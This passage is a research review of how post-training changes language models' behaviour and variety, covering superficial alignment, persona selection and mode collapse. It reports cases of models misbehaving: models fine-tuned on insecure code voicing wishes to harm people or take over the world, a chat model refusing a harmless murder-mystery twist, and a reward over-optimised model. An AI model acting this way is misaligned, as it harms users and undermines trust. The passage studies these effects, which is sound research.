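Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. The best prompt contained a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, so the base model did not have to work out what to say. Lake and colleagues also counted only the closest of five base-model responses, whereas the chat model's figure is an average over pairs. The test shows that the base model can write such an answer when it has an outline and several tries, but not how often it would produce the same content unaided. The test was also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters.

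Lake and colleagues make a better case about the loss of variety. On the disputed questions, the average response grew from 37 words for the base model to 412 for the chat model. The base model usually answered yes or no, so a user had to sample repeatedly to see both sides. The chat model's responses were much more alike, but most gave both sides. When a base response contained something that the chat response left out, GPT-4 generally rated the base response as unhelpful. So on questions like these, part of the measured drop in variety comes from combining several answers into one. This does not apply to stories or poems, because a single response cannot combine several alternative plots in the same way.

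### Available behaviour and default behaviour

These experiments test whether a behaviour is available, meaning that some prompt or a handful of samples will produce it. Users mostly see a model's default behaviour, which is how it responds to an ordinary request with no special prompt, and this can be very different. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with the plain template and 4.29 with the URIAL prompt. It could decline a harmful request but usually did not without that prompt, while the chat model scored 5.00 with no examples to copy.

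Even if a model learned its compliments from web text, RLHF can still be the reason that users see them so often. Pointing out that the web is full of flattery therefore does not answer a complaint about flattery from a model trained with RLHF. By the same reasoning, RLHF deserves credit for help that a base model could have given but rarely did.

Feedback also makes some behaviour learned in pretraining rare. Lin and colleagues found that base Mistral with the URIAL prompt correctly said that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the tuned version denied it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

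Much of the base model's behaviour also survives post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it came from the source file of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem. GPT-3 had continued the request about the moon landing in much the same way.

### How much information it takes

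Vergara-Browne and colleagues put a number on the distance between having an ability and using it. They take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, and ask for the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, examples for further training or small changes to the weights, and its length includes the compressed size of whatever it contains. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it.

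On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A text of that length is a short paragraph, which could not teach anyone arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

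Reaching a base model's best score could take a far longer program. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stopped improving on GSM8K only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. This fits the distinction between available and default behaviour well.

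Two cautions apply to this comparison. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so easier access to behaviour learned in pretraining was not the only gain. SmolLM3's post-training data, like Olmo 3's, also included the training sets for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the improvement.

A similar count for human feedback also supports the selection view. A labeller can rank nine responses in 362,880 orders, so one complete ranking holds at most 18.5 bits. The rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts hold at most about 76 kilobytes, excluding the text of the prompts and responses. That is very little room for new facts about the world, but plenty to indicate which of a model's existing kinds of response people prefer.

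### Objections from further training

If post-training only taught style, a few examples should be enough and more should add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

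$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, doubling the examples would improve the score by about 15%, and doubling the score would take 32 times as many examples. Under such a law, returns diminish but continue past the first thousand examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with more data, and their number correlated almost perfectly with the total number of mistakes.

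They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the second 46.5%, yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, it chose the first copy's in 84.4% of cases. A model that has learned only an assistant's manner can therefore win such a comparison while getting most of the problems wrong. This casts doubt on the URIAL scores as well, because they came from the same kind of judge.

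Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never included a specific level of performance. A short program can bring a model to most of its final score even if the last few points require a great deal of information, so both sets of results may be right. This reply saves the hypothesis but weakens it, because post-training could now teach a model a good deal, provided that the model could already reach a respectable score with little added information.

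*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge differently, as only what a model can gain from a change to its last layer, which turns its internal state into words. That wasn't enough for good performance on GSM8K, but it was enough for much of the safety training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on a general instruction dataset had raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 20%, and adding back the superficial part of its original tuning cut the rate to 5%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing the last layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so failing to produce an ability this way doesn't show that it was missing.

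Raghavendra and colleagues also tested knowledge, with questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no later news, it answered 32% correctly. They use these figures as a baseline for teaching the model the new facts, and report that the fine-tuned model made better use of those facts. But the rise from 8% to 32% came before anyone supplied the facts, so it must come from better guessing or better recall, which looks more like selection than new knowledge.

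Raghavendra and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that post-training teaches only style. Because all of this training was supervised, the results do not show whether preference training also teaches more than style.

### Does training choose a character?

The persona selection model makes its most distinctive predictions about behaviour that no one trained. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. A theory on which training only strengthens the rewarded response does not predict this. The result makes sense if the code is evidence about its author, since someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious.

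Other researchers repeated the training with almost the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. The broad change in behaviour disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request suggests an obliging programmer, not a malicious one. The effect could also be smaller for a reason unrelated to character, since such a prompt already makes insecure code likely and the model therefore has less to learn from each example.

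Evidence from inside the models helps decide between these explanations. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controlled much of the harmful behaviour after this sort of training. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The base versions already had this direction, which apparently represented human characters with similar traits. So post-training seems to reuse representations of character formed in pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that inherited representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their own account.

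They are also unsure how complete their account is. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message. The user promises to toss a coin and assign a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. After the final words, "it came up", Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it strongly favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model generally gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

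An AI's preference between tasks doesn't affect a coin flip, and the user, not the Assistant, writes the words that follow. A model that only predicted text, given some evidence about the Assistant, should therefore also have stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues judge that the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would preserve a looser form of the persona account.

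Studies disagree about whether post-training can teach models new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), whose models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. In one comparison of a model before and after post-training, fewer than 1% of the internal features were new, but these were often involved in refusals and other behaviour that users notice. Marks and colleagues expect selection to become a less complete explanation with much larger post-training runs, but they saw no clear sign of this in 2025, even though runs grew substantially that year.

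### Political structure in one model

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what happens to a behaviour that post-training makes rare. It compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, mostly about politics, history or science. The base version often took a side. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, and it did the same for the American Civil Liberties Union. The Instruct version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

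To investigate what caused the change, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scores along this direction ranged over 1.75 points in the base model but only 0.40 in the Instruct model. Five internal features associated with partisan arguments were occasionally active in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Artificially increasing the activity of one of them made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a balanced description. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output.

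The first half of this conclusion has some support. The Instruct model contains a direction that distinguishes the parties, and in Tam's earlier work, steering the model strongly along it made its text partisan. But this also means the connection is weakened rather than cut. There is less evidence that the direction was inherited, because Tam found it in the Instruct model and did not search for one in the base model. Tam notes that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship. The best sign of inheritance is that raising the partisan features changed the base model's text in the expected way.

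Tam also points out that artificial pushes moved the internal score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the representation still responds. But the amounts had to be equal, because adding a fixed quantity to the internal state shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned.

This single example shows that a model can give balanced answers by default and still carry a usable distinction between the parties, so neutral output is not evidence that partisan behaviour has become unavailable. It does not show how common this is. Because the Instruct version had also been through instruction tuning, the comparison cannot identify RLHF as the cause, although the paper's subtitle does.

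### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Recent base models may be easy to turn into assistants because their pretraining data includes text written by earlier assistants. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that a predictive model might predict the output of other AI systems without anyone realising. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current assistants adopt, but they do not measure the effect.

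They do cite a relevant experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of pretraining text that describes AI systems behaving badly or well. The assistants trained from the resulting models behaved worse or better accordingly. This is good evidence that text about AI affects an assistant's default character even after post-training. However, these texts were descriptions, and chatbot transcripts might have a different effect. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same data, except with chatbot transcripts removed for one of them, and compare how readily each answers a plain request.

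Older models offer a partial check. Meta's model card for Llama 2 puts the end of its pretraining data at September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so that data can have contained very little chatbot text. With the URIAL prompt, the 70-billion-parameter base model still performed as well as the tuned version. A base model therefore doesn't need to have been trained on chatbot transcripts to imitate an assistant when it has examples to follow. The Llama 2 result doesn't show whether transcripts in later pretraining data have made that behaviour more common without examples.

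Newer models may learn behaviour in pretraining that earlier models acquired through RLHF. Suppose raters in 2023 liked numbered lists, RLHF made one assistant produce them constantly, and people posted millions of its answers online. A base model trained on those pages in 2026 would produce more lists before receiving any feedback. Someone who compared samples from that model before and after RLHF would then attribute the habit to pretraining and miss its origin in the earlier assistant's RLHF.

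## The view that the training examples matter more than the algorithm

If chatbot transcripts in pretraining data can pass one assistant's habits on to another, the examples developers choose for post-training can presumably do so more directly. Some researchers therefore doubt that the choice between SFT, DPO and RLHF explains much about how a model responds. They look first at who or what wrote the examples and how varied they were. On this view, a model that only imitates examples can become as narrow as one trained with RLHF. Many people wrongly blamed RLHF for the narrow answers of one early model.

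### A model with a favourite random number

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus, compares two OpenAI models, the original GPT-3 (davinci) and an instruction-following model (text-davinci-002). janus asked both for a random integer between 0 and 100 and recorded the probability of each number. The probabilities were fairly even for davinci, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

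People also have favourites when they pick a number, so a model that imitates people should share them. To test whether imitation explained the model's preferences, janus wrote prompts in which a fair die supplied the number, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. On other prompts it usually chose 97, 33 or 42, and its most likely number had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if all 101 numbers were equally likely. Its ranking of the numbers also bore little relation to davinci's, so training had apparently not just exaggerated the older model's preferences.

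When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, often giving a single token more than 99% probability. When janus rewrote parts of the reply by hand and let the model continue, it often came back to the same closing sentence, that individuals must decide for themselves. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, hardly changed the replies at 1.4, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before the model gave a different answer.

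The post's original title ended with the words "due to RLHF". Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, but supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption that OpenAI had used RLHF.

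The correction shows that a model can become this narrow without reinforcement learning. Human feedback could still be responsible, because labellers chose which responses the model would imitate. If they gave full marks to 30% of a model's cautious answers and 10% of its blunt ones, a dataset of top-rated answers would have three times the original ratio of cautious to blunt, and SFT would train the model to reproduce that ratio. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have imitated habits that reinforcement learning had created.

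janus's post also describes two models that became narrow through optimisation against a reward. In one, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a model too far against a reward for positive sentiment. According to Paul Christiano, who worked there, its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The other was a summariser that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimised, which squeezed posts about all sorts of problems into one template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees". The reward evidently mattered in these cases, whatever happened with text-davinci-002.

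Random numbers are also an awkward test, because neither kind of human data can easily teach randomness. A comment under the post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asks what a labeller should write when a prompt requests a random number between 1 and 10. A demonstration can contain only one number. A large group of labellers might cover all ten, but the model would also learn which numbers they favour. Another commenter points out that a reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot reward a good spread of responses.

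### The same test on a model trained with RLHF

OpenAI did use RLHF, with PPO, on the next model in the series, text-davinci-003. A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeats janus's test on this model and finds that the preference for 97 is gone. It also compares the entropy of answers from text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, which was probably the base model for the other two. The comparison uses four prompts, two from janus and two that imitate a computer session, and the models' order by entropy is not consistent across them.

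The author also revisited a story that had puzzled janus, in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out early. The original davinci model did much the same, with the narrator leaving in six of ten continuations. But the author sampled these at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely tokens and so makes any model's samples more alike. This shows that a base model can also repeat an ending, but not that it does so as often as a tuned model at ordinary temperatures.

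The author suggests that RLHF may preserve variety better than SFT because its KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This is possible, but the formula for the best distribution under a penalty shows that the model can still move far when β is small. The comparison can't show whether the explanation is right, because OpenAI published little about how it trained either model, and the models' training data may have differed as much as the methods did.

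The essayist Gwern objected in the discussion of the post that the entropy of the next token does not measure what users notice. In Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry. It kept writing rhyming verse after Gwern asked for something else, and its imitations of Japanese waka all read like greetings cards. Gwern compares the model to a grandmaster who, against a weak opponent, may have many good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, a story with 40 places where two wordings are equally likely has 40 bits of entropy and about a trillion versions, but they could all have the same ending, such as a wedding.

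The objection to the measurement is sound. Next-token entropy measures the variety of random numbers well because each number is a whole answer in one token, but a poem's variety lies in its subject, form and tone. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports this distinction, finding that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs differently. Gwern proposed comparing embeddings of whole texts. The post's author had tried this, but the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. Gwern's own evidence is one experienced user's impression of two models, without a count.

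Even for numbers, a single measure can mislead, because a balanced count can hide a strong pattern. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that when aligned models (those with post-training) write a sequence of numbers from 0 to 10, they use the numbers much more evenly than base models do. This is partly because they rarely repeat a number. A truly random sequence of ten such numbers has only about a 0.15% chance of containing no repeats.

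In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern attributes the loss of variety to RLHF and similar methods, but adds that it also spreads through training data. So many companies and researchers use ChatGPT to write, rate and rewrite training text that even models without RLHF come to imitate its sameness. If so, RLHF can make responses less varied even in models that weren't trained with it, through SFT examples as well as pretraining data.

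### Summaries before and after reinforcement learning

The best evidence against the data view comes from an experiment that followed models through SFT and RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used PPO with β = 0.05 to raise the SFT model's score.

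Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model for each of 500 posts. They measured variety by the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between embeddings, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. Variety was much lower after RLHF on the first two measures and about the same on the third. Models from another family, OPT, showed the same trends at several sizes.

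The researchers also took one summary of each post and measured how much these differed from post to post. RLHF reduced this variety slightly, which suggests the model had drifted towards a common style whatever it was summarising. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they used it without reinforcement learning, by drawing 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-N sampling, left the variety across posts at least as high as under SFT on the first two measures. The same human judgements therefore had different effects depending on how the researchers used them, which is hard to explain if only the data matter.

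When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries of each post became less varied and their quality fell, although in theory a larger β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Real PPO training evidently did not follow the formula here, which is hard to explain by the objective alone. The details of the algorithm may therefore matter more than its stated goal.

Kirk and colleagues did not find the effect in initial tests on their other task, following general instructions. They compared SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a project that had trained both from the same LLaMA base, and saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect their measures are the reason, because these suit short texts, while answers to instructions are long and RLHF tends to make them longer.

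Another possible explanation is the training data. People on Reddit wrote the summaries for the first task, so the SFT model learned from thousands of writers. For the instruction-following task, text-davinci-003 wrote the SFT examples. A model that copies the answers of one RLHF-trained assistant may have little variety left for its own RLHF stage to remove. Kirk and colleagues did not test this, and the two tasks differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, how much RLHF narrows a model would depend on how much variety the SFT examples had left in it, which would reconcile their results with the view that the training examples matter more than the algorithm.

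### One recipe with two sets of examples

The study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues gives the data view its strongest support. They tested 13 saved versions (checkpoints) of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and disputed questions. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over these tasks.

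| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

Most of the variety that the Think line lost disappeared during SFT. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written the SFT examples, and Karouzos and colleagues think the similarity of those models' answers caused the loss. The SFT examples for the Instruct line came from several sources, including three versions of GPT. Instruct kept more variety through SFT and then lost much of it during DPO. If DPO had a fixed effect on variety, it should have removed similar amounts from both lines, but it didn't.

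Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much variety remained after SFT. After Think's SFT stage, preferred and rejected responses were both close to what the model already tended to write, so DPO had little to push apart. The Instruct model still gave a wider range of answers, and DPO reduced the rarer ones. This account fits the numbers, but the two model lines also used different preference pairs, so the variety left after SFT may not be the only reason.

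The responses mainly lost variety in meaning. The average distance between two responses to a prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. By the Vendi score, 16 base responses amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 responses from either finished model to about 1.8. On disputed questions from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Such questions often have several defensible answers, so the loss is harder to justify there than in arithmetic.

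Reinforcement learning sometimes had a larger effect. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, the largest loss on a single task from any stage other than SFT. The choice of reward also mattered in the RL-Zero models, which were trained without SFT or DPO. Those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the variety on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

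Training hardly changed how reliably the RL-Zero models solved GSM8K problems, so unsurprisingly their responses remained varied. They solved between 50% and 61% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with about 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero's own 93%, which is for variety, shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model, but not that it could have made these models as reliable as Think while preserving their variety.

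### How much of the lost variety was error

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured correct responses separately to distinguish a loss of varied mistakes from a loss of different correct answers. Suppose the distance between all responses falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the distance between correct ones from 0.30 to 0.20. The second drop is half the first, so half of the total drop is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing varied mistakes.

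The real share was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions about its form, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%. So the complaint that post-training destroys useful variety and the reply that it mostly removes errors are each true of some tasks.

The base model answered a GSM8K problem correctly in eight or nine of 16 attempts, and by Vendi score these correct answers amounted to about 1.7 distinct ones. Think and Instruct gave about 15 correct answers per problem, but these amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 distinct ones. Vendi scores tend to rise with sample size, so the comparison probably understates the narrowing.

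The narrowing reduces the benefit of voting, which means sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A comparison on algebra avoids that problem, because one of the RL-Zero models and a Think model without written reasoning both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and only 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

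Stories have no errors to remove. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished model to about 2.6. Yet a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of pairs. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety and won about half of its comparisons. The gain in quality and the loss of variety came together, but the judge compared only two stories at a time, so its preferences don't reflect how often a plot recurs across many stories. A separate test for contradictions still found differences between the stories, so they were not simply copies.

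### What the Olmo comparison can attribute to data

In their abstract, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the collapse to the composition of the training data. In their discussion, they claim more cautiously that the data influenced when and how sharply each line lost variety, but not how much remained at the end. The cautious claim fits the results better, since Think kept 38% of its variety and Instruct 34%, although they had trained on different examples. On this evidence, a developer who changes only the SFT data might delay the loss without preventing it.

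The two lines are also not independent, because Instruct's SFT stage began from the Think model after Think's SFT, not from the base model. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The first reduced variety to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%. This is the best evidence in the study that examples matter, because supervised fine-tuning on a broader collection restored some of the variety that earlier fine-tuning had removed. But Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining a collapsed model may itself have contributed to the recovery. Training a version of Instruct from the base model would show how much it contributed.

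Instruct's examples came from a different number of models, but they also left out written reasoning and added function calls, in which a model hands part of a task to other software. Any of these changes could have affected variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend that developers draw on more than two models for their SFT data. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but they did not vary the number of source models on its own.

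The models that generated the training examples also complicate the division between data and algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so its examples may have carried the effects of that algorithm into Think. Within Olmo 3's own training, the loss is attributable to SFT, but some of it may come from the earlier reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1. Leike's remark raises the same problem for text-davinci-002.

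The study also provides little evidence about RLHF in the original sense, because Olmo 3's recipe does not include it and even the preference pairs were largely synthetic. This could matter because human judgements have their own bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han, discussed next, cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured text that was more probable under a base model, even among equally correct responses. Preference data with this bias would push a model towards conventional answers, and a small β would magnify the push. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage cannot show this effect because its verifiable rewards do not use human judgements.

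### Fine-tuning that adds variety

If examples decide how varied a model is, then suitable examples should be able to widen its responses as well as narrow them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this against the variety found among people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. If response i has probability p_i, then

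$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2$$

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

Suppose 50% of people answer yes to a survey question, 30% answer no and 20% are unsure. Two people then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that answers yes 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly has a collision probability of 0.66, so its R is about 0.66/0.38 = 1.74, which means it has collapsed. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a collision probability of 0.33 and an R of about 0.88, so it has not collapsed, though its answers don't match people's either.

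To see what fine-tuning does to R, Skobelev and colleagues imagine repeating the same training run many times on fresh samples of data. Let b be the difference between the average trained model and the target p, and let V be the variance between runs. The average ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\left[V+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets can never be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can be positive or negative, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to answers that are common among people, as in the model that treats all three answers alike. Fine-tuning on limited data can therefore make a model's answers too repetitive or too varied.

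The variance term arises because a small sample is usually lopsided. If a model just copied the frequencies in n examples, its expected collision probability would be C(p) + (1 − C(p))/n. For a question on which people split evenly, C(p) is 0.5, and the model's expected value would be 0.6 with five answers and 0.501 with 500. A developer who provides only a few responses to each kind of prompt may therefore teach a model to give a narrower range of answers than the people who wrote them would give.

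Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here q is the model's distribution. The proof starts with pairs of independent responses. The probability that the two responses match, called the collision probability, differs between people and the model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the largest gap in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Pairs have twice the divergence of single responses, so the limit is the square root of the single-response divergence. SFT lowers this divergence when it fits the target data better, so a sufficiently good fit must bring the model's collision probability close to the human one.

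The guarantee is weaker for open-ended writing than for surveys. With a divergence of 0.01, the survey model's collision probability must lie between 0.28 and 0.48, which is informative. But suppose people could give 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, so that their collision probability is 0.0001. Even a divergence of 0.0001 would allow the model's collision probability to reach about 0.01, which corresponds to about 99 equally likely responses. A model could therefore fit very well by this measure and still lose 99% of the variety.

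The experiments support the main prediction. Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities, using different amounts of data, and the models erred in both directions. They then fine-tuned four existing instruction-tuned models, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but with enough human answers, all four came close to 1 on every survey. On solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

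So ordinary SFT can make a post-trained model's answers more varied, without a special method for preserving variety. But this depends on training with many real answers from the population that the model should resemble. If a developer fine-tunes on one chatbot's answers instead, the same theorem implies that the answers of a model that fits them well will vary as little as the chatbot's.

The result also shows a difference between SFT and RLHF that more data cannot remove. If people's own answers split 60–40, as the raters' preferences did in the earlier example, a perfect fit by SFT gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, whereas the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 gives it about 98% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that such effects of the objective persist however much preference data a developer collects. Their findings support the data view for SFT but do not affect the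 case against the RLHF objective.

### The same dispute about generalisation

Researchers have had a similar argument about generalisation, meaning how well a model handles tasks that differ from its training examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the common claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. It traces much of the apparent memorisation to training sets that repeat the same instructions word for word, rather than to the algorithm. When the researchers varied the instructions and included written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their decision-making tests.

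*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a more limited result. In its simplified setting, a problem has K possible methods, and SFT generalizes to new mixtures of them if each method in the mixture made up at least 1/log K of the training answers, or about 14% when there are 1,000 methods. Reinforcement learning explores and learns a balanced distribution over the answers. This contrasts with the earlier result that equal rewards leave a familiar method far ahead of a rare one, so the balance probably depends on the proof's assumptions. Even in this setting, SFT does well only on methods that its examples cover thoroughly.

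*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a case where better examples did not make SFT work. The researchers trained models to predict facts about their own behaviour, then tested them on related tasks with other answer formats. All six formats they tried for the SFT examples left the model worse on the full set of tests than before training. Reinforcement learning on the same data did best, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning came second. The researchers suggest that SFT had tied the model to one answer format. These results concern accuracy, not variety, but they show that the algorithm can matter a great deal when the data stay the same.

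### The chat template as a trigger

Some of the lost variety may depend on how a prompt is formatted. Developers usually wrap each conversation in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues that found these templates cause diversity collapse. A plausible reason is that the markers accompany nearly every post-training example, so a model learns to associate them with a typical assistant answer.

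janus's experiments with text-davinci-002 point the same way. Questions and instructions were very likely to produce stereotyped answers. When janus instead had the model imitate a Python interpreter that was printing a random number, the probabilities became fairly flat, and flatter than davinci's. Placing the same code inside a chat made the effect much weaker. The conversational format seems to have called up the narrow behaviour, while the model could still produce a wider range of numbers in another setting.

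The later post from Conjecture provides some evidence against a general rule. All the models it compared gave varied answers to prompts that looked like a computer session, and its author's early attempts to make the answers collapse by rewriting those prompts as questions failed. The number of prompts was small in both cases.

If templates are a major cause of the loss of variety, then the loss is partly default behaviour, and some of the base model's range remains available. The Olmo 3 study does not rule this out. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning from Think's responses and found that variety did not recover, but the reasoning is a different part of the format from the template. A direct test would give the trained model the same requests with and without the template, and check that any extra variety did not come from responses that ignored the request.

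### An experiment that would separate data from algorithm

The existing studies each change part of the training. Slocum and colleagues changed the objective but kept the preference data fixed, and the variety of responses changed. Kirk and colleagues added reinforcement learning to one SFT model, and variety fell. The Olmo 3 lines followed the same sequence of stages with different examples, and they lost variety at different points. To compare the influence of the examples and the algorithm, researchers would have to vary them independently in one experiment.

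Researchers could start with one base model and two sets of SFT responses to the same prompts, one written by a single chatbot and the other by several thousand people. Both sets would have the same average length and share of correct answers. After SFT on each set, they would make three copies of each model and train them using the same human judgements. The first copy would receive further SFT on the responses that raters preferred, the second DPO on the full preference pairs, and the third PPO with a reward model trained on those pairs. The researchers would need to compare all six models at the same level of quality, since a method that had trained for longer might otherwise seem to produce a narrower range of responses.

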